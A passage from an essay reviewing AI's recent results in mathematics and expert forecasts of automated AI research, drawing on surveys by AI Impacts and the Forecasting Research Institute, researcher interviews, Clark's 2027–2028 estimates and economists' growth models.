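Companies announce the problems AI solves and seldom mention the ones it failed to solve, so a list of successes overstates how well AI usually does. For a fairer measure, Epoch AI chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance, and AI solved 2 of them, about 3 percent, on a fixed budget. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 10 percent.

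At 2 in 68, an AI system would have to try about 24,500 problems to solve 722. The two sets of problems differ in difficulty, and in the model and computing power used, so this is not an estimate of how many problems OpenAI tried. But a system could produce hundreds of published results while failing on the great majority of its attempts. This may matter little for science, because computers can easily discard failed proofs. A low success rate is a much bigger problem when each attempt takes six months in a laboratory.

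The choice of problem also creates a selection effect. Among thousands of open questions, some famous ones happen to suit AI, and these will be solved first. The Riemann hypothesis doesn't fit this explanation well, because people had named it for decades as the result that would show AI had reached a new level, so nobody could have picked it afterwards for being easy. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates says he thinks we will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook people in perhaps the hardest of mental activities.

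### Originality

Generations of able people who knew the standard methods have failed to solve many long-open problems. Some argue that if AI can solve them, it must be producing ideas that those people didn't have, which would weaken the claim that it can only recombine its training data. Terence Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

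The proof seems to rely more on combining known theories. Tao's first impression was that it draws on the full power of modern number theory, and another mathematician thought it contained nearly everything the field had produced in 50 years. No single person could easily have held all of that in mind. Combining known theories on this scale is also a kind of originality, and the chain of theta lifts was new to the experts who have looked at it. I think the proof is strong evidence against a low ceiling on AI's originality in solving problems.

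This result is weaker evidence of the originality that foundational advances need. Riemann gave mathematicians a new way to think about numbers when he discovered that the zeros of a function determine how the primes are distributed. He also posed the question that Alpöge and Claude answered 167 years later. Their answer may still become foundational. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, said that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, like a Rosetta Stone (International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*).

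The November results in computer science may be a better place to look for new concepts. Root.cz reports that several of them share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with more than two dimensions), and suggests that AI is creating general tools as well as solving separate problems. If so, other researchers should soon be using the framework on questions nobody gave the AI.

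## What experts forecast

No existing result can show how fast research will move in the 2030s, so much of the debate relies on forecasts. Most forecasts give a date by which AI will have some ability. A few estimate how fast technology would then advance, and hardly any cover changes to the foundations of a field.

### A tenfold speed-up after human-level AI

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In one question, it asks them to assume that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to estimate the chance that global technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten. In the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median answer was 20 percent for a speed-up within two years and 80 percent for one within thirty years, the same as in 2016. The typical respondent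 therefore thought a large speed-up was likely, but probably not within two years of machines being able to do all the research.

A tenfold increase could still be a one-off speed-up. Another question covers the argument for a feedback loop, in which AI does nearly all research and development and so speeds up technology, including AI, until progress is more than ten times faster, all in under five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in every round up to 2023, a majority thought this argument was either likely to be right or had an "about even" chance of being right.

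The expected date of human-level AI has moved closer.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates in the last two columns should be nearly the same. In the latest round they are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts can't fully explain why. How the dates in each column changed between rounds is therefore better evidence than any single date.

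AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before most of the AI results in mathematics and biology. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of the 19,874 invitations got a response. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

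### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys superforecasters, who have an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, and a standing panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The institute counts AI as artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Including the chance that it doesn't would make these dates somewhat later.

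An earlier question dealt more directly with the pace of research. It described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, independently develops new cures for cancer, and writes prize-worthy novels. On average, experts expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario best matched what had happened. The institute first presented the figure as a 23 percent probability and corrected it after a critic objected, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two measures differ because an expert who was certain that the rapid scenario would not be the best match could still answer 23, if they expected 23 percent of the panel to choose it wrongly.

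### What AI researchers said in interviews

Surveys seldom record people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI that builds better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. They asked whether the researchers expected this and whether they doubted any part of it.

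Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 doubted explosive growth for technical reasons, so at least 11 must have both named that risk and doubted explosive growth.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. Everyone at the leading companies said that colleagues discussed these scenarios regularly and that their superiors encouraged this. One academic said that anyone who raised them at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

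The study is more useful for understanding researchers' views than for estimating how common those views are. The team invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Some came through personal contacts. Field identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the researchers into those who saw a clear path and those who saw obstacles.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

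In May 2026, Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement at about 30 percent by the end of 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028. In Import AI, he defines this as a leading model being able to train its own successor without help. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model sooner.

His evidence is mostly about engineering. In one test, AI agents fine-tuned small language models and by March 2026 achieved about half the improvement that human researchers did. In another, Anthropic's models sped up the training of a small language model by an average of 2.9 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make the training four times faster.

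Clark gives 2027 a lower chance because he thinks AI research needs some unorthodox ideas, and AI had not yet produced any that transformed a field. The best evidence of AI creativity he had then was a project in which a Google model tried about 700 Erdős problems and solved 13, one of them mildly interesting. The results of October and November 2026 are much stronger, so by his own reasoning the chance for 2027 should now be higher. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

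*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. Its 22 authors include Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They accept Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the productivity gains from automation are approaching the threshold for an explosion but have not yet reached it. They also report that, according to some "tentative extrapolations", AI will by mid-2028 complete AI research projects that take months.

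The extrapolation from METR's time horizons depends heavily on the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every three months, it reaches almost four years of full-time work by mid-2028. If it doubles every four months, as one researcher in Field and colleagues' study assumes for planning, it reaches about nine months. At the older rate of seven months, it reaches little more than one month. All these figures are for tasks that AI completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) says that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody can yet confirm that the trend has continued.

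Chan and colleagues also estimate how much research automated systems could do. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens in an eight-hour research task. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, those computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million.

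In Chan and colleagues' model, fully automating research makes AI progress ten times faster in about 17 months. The model uses an average λ of 1.40, although the usual maximum in the Jones model is 1. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would produce 2.6 times the yearly improvement, which is hard to believe if they sometimes duplicate one another's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same returns to research lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so the conclusion still holds. A more serious problem is that the ninth doubling of efficiency in their calculation takes about 15 days, while training a leading model can now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow steps would limit progress. They also expect that after 2028 there will be too little new internet text to sustain the current rate of progress, though AI that learns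 from its own checked attempts may need less of it.

### Economists' forecasts

Some economists expect much less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.66 percent over ten years. His estimate covers tasks that the AI of the time could do or assist with. He left out changes to the process of science because he did not think large advances of that kind were likely within ten years, so his forecast assumes that AI will not greatly speed up science in that period.

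Other economists' models cover a much wider range. Growth rises only slightly in the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios, while the simulation by Davidson and colleagues produces a singularity. Neither paper presents its results as probabilities.

Clark's forecast and a low-growth forecast could both come true. An AI model might train its successor in 2028 while the economy keeps growing at about 2 percent, because companies are still reorganising and new drugs are still in trials.

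### Why the groups disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AI speeding up its own development. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, and 26.2 percent said that AI capable of this already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll is too small to show what the field thinks, but it illustrates the problem. Someone who counts AI that writes code for its successor will say yes, while someone who requires acceleration without more people or chips will agree with Chan and colleagues that it hasn't happened.

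Experts also disagree about what would limit progress. In 11 of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers named computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. Economists tend to give more weight to the slow steps outside a computer, which matter less in forecasts of AI software progress alone.

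Experts have different incentives. AI companies raise money on the expectation of rapid progress. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Sam Altman has said we are already "in the singularity", and investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into a start-up aiming to build self-improving AI. Academics answer to reviewers, who reward criticism, and they remember earlier promises in the field that were not kept.

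Company researchers also see systems months before anyone else. Half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view expected companies to reserve for internal use any models that can do AI research. OpenAI's October manuscripts came from a model it had not released. Outsiders who forecast from public models may therefore have old information. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, so company researchers' confidence isn't all due to what they have seen there. Giving sceptical academics early access and recording whether their forecasts change would help separate the two explanations.

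### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have often underestimated how soon AI would pass a clearly defined test. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's 2026 report on the future of AI research says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

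In 2025 the institute's panel forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 30 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 81 percent or more, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed its formal checks in November 2026. Few of these experts can have expected a proof so soon, though a strict reading of the question might require AI to do the work alone, or the Clay Institute to recognise the proof.

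AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who made forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. These forecasters expected AI to do every cognitive task better than people by 2030, much earlier than the academic surveys suggest.

Although experts can be too pessimistic about what AI can do, they have sometimes been too optimistic about how much it helps people work. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks from 16 experienced programmers' own software projects. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40 percent, but the programmers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Later tools are much better, so the result is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed in 2026.

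### From AI's abilities to foundational science

Clark's forecast could come true without any foundational advance. He thinks AI research progresses mostly by work that resembles putting together Lego bricks, and less by discoveries like general relativity. Researchers make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. He argues that AI may therefore automate its own development without inventing anything radical, though more slowly than if it could make radical inventions.

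Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that is generally better than people might not significantly speed up technological progress, because of weak links such as experiments and regulation. A doctoral student in Field and colleagues' study expected AI to improve the training of language models within a year or two, but thought milestones in biology would take longer. The student also doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

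AI Impacts' question about a tenfold speed-up is more relevant, but it is about technology. Better batteries, cheaper chips and faster drug design could produce that speed-up without new scientific concepts. A forecast of foundational advances would need a different question. For example, specialists in 2050 could count the results that changed the basis of their field in 2027–2036 and in 1997–2006, and forecasters could predict how the two counts will compare. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its panel to predict later judgements of this kind, but it would have to wait until 2050 to score these answers.
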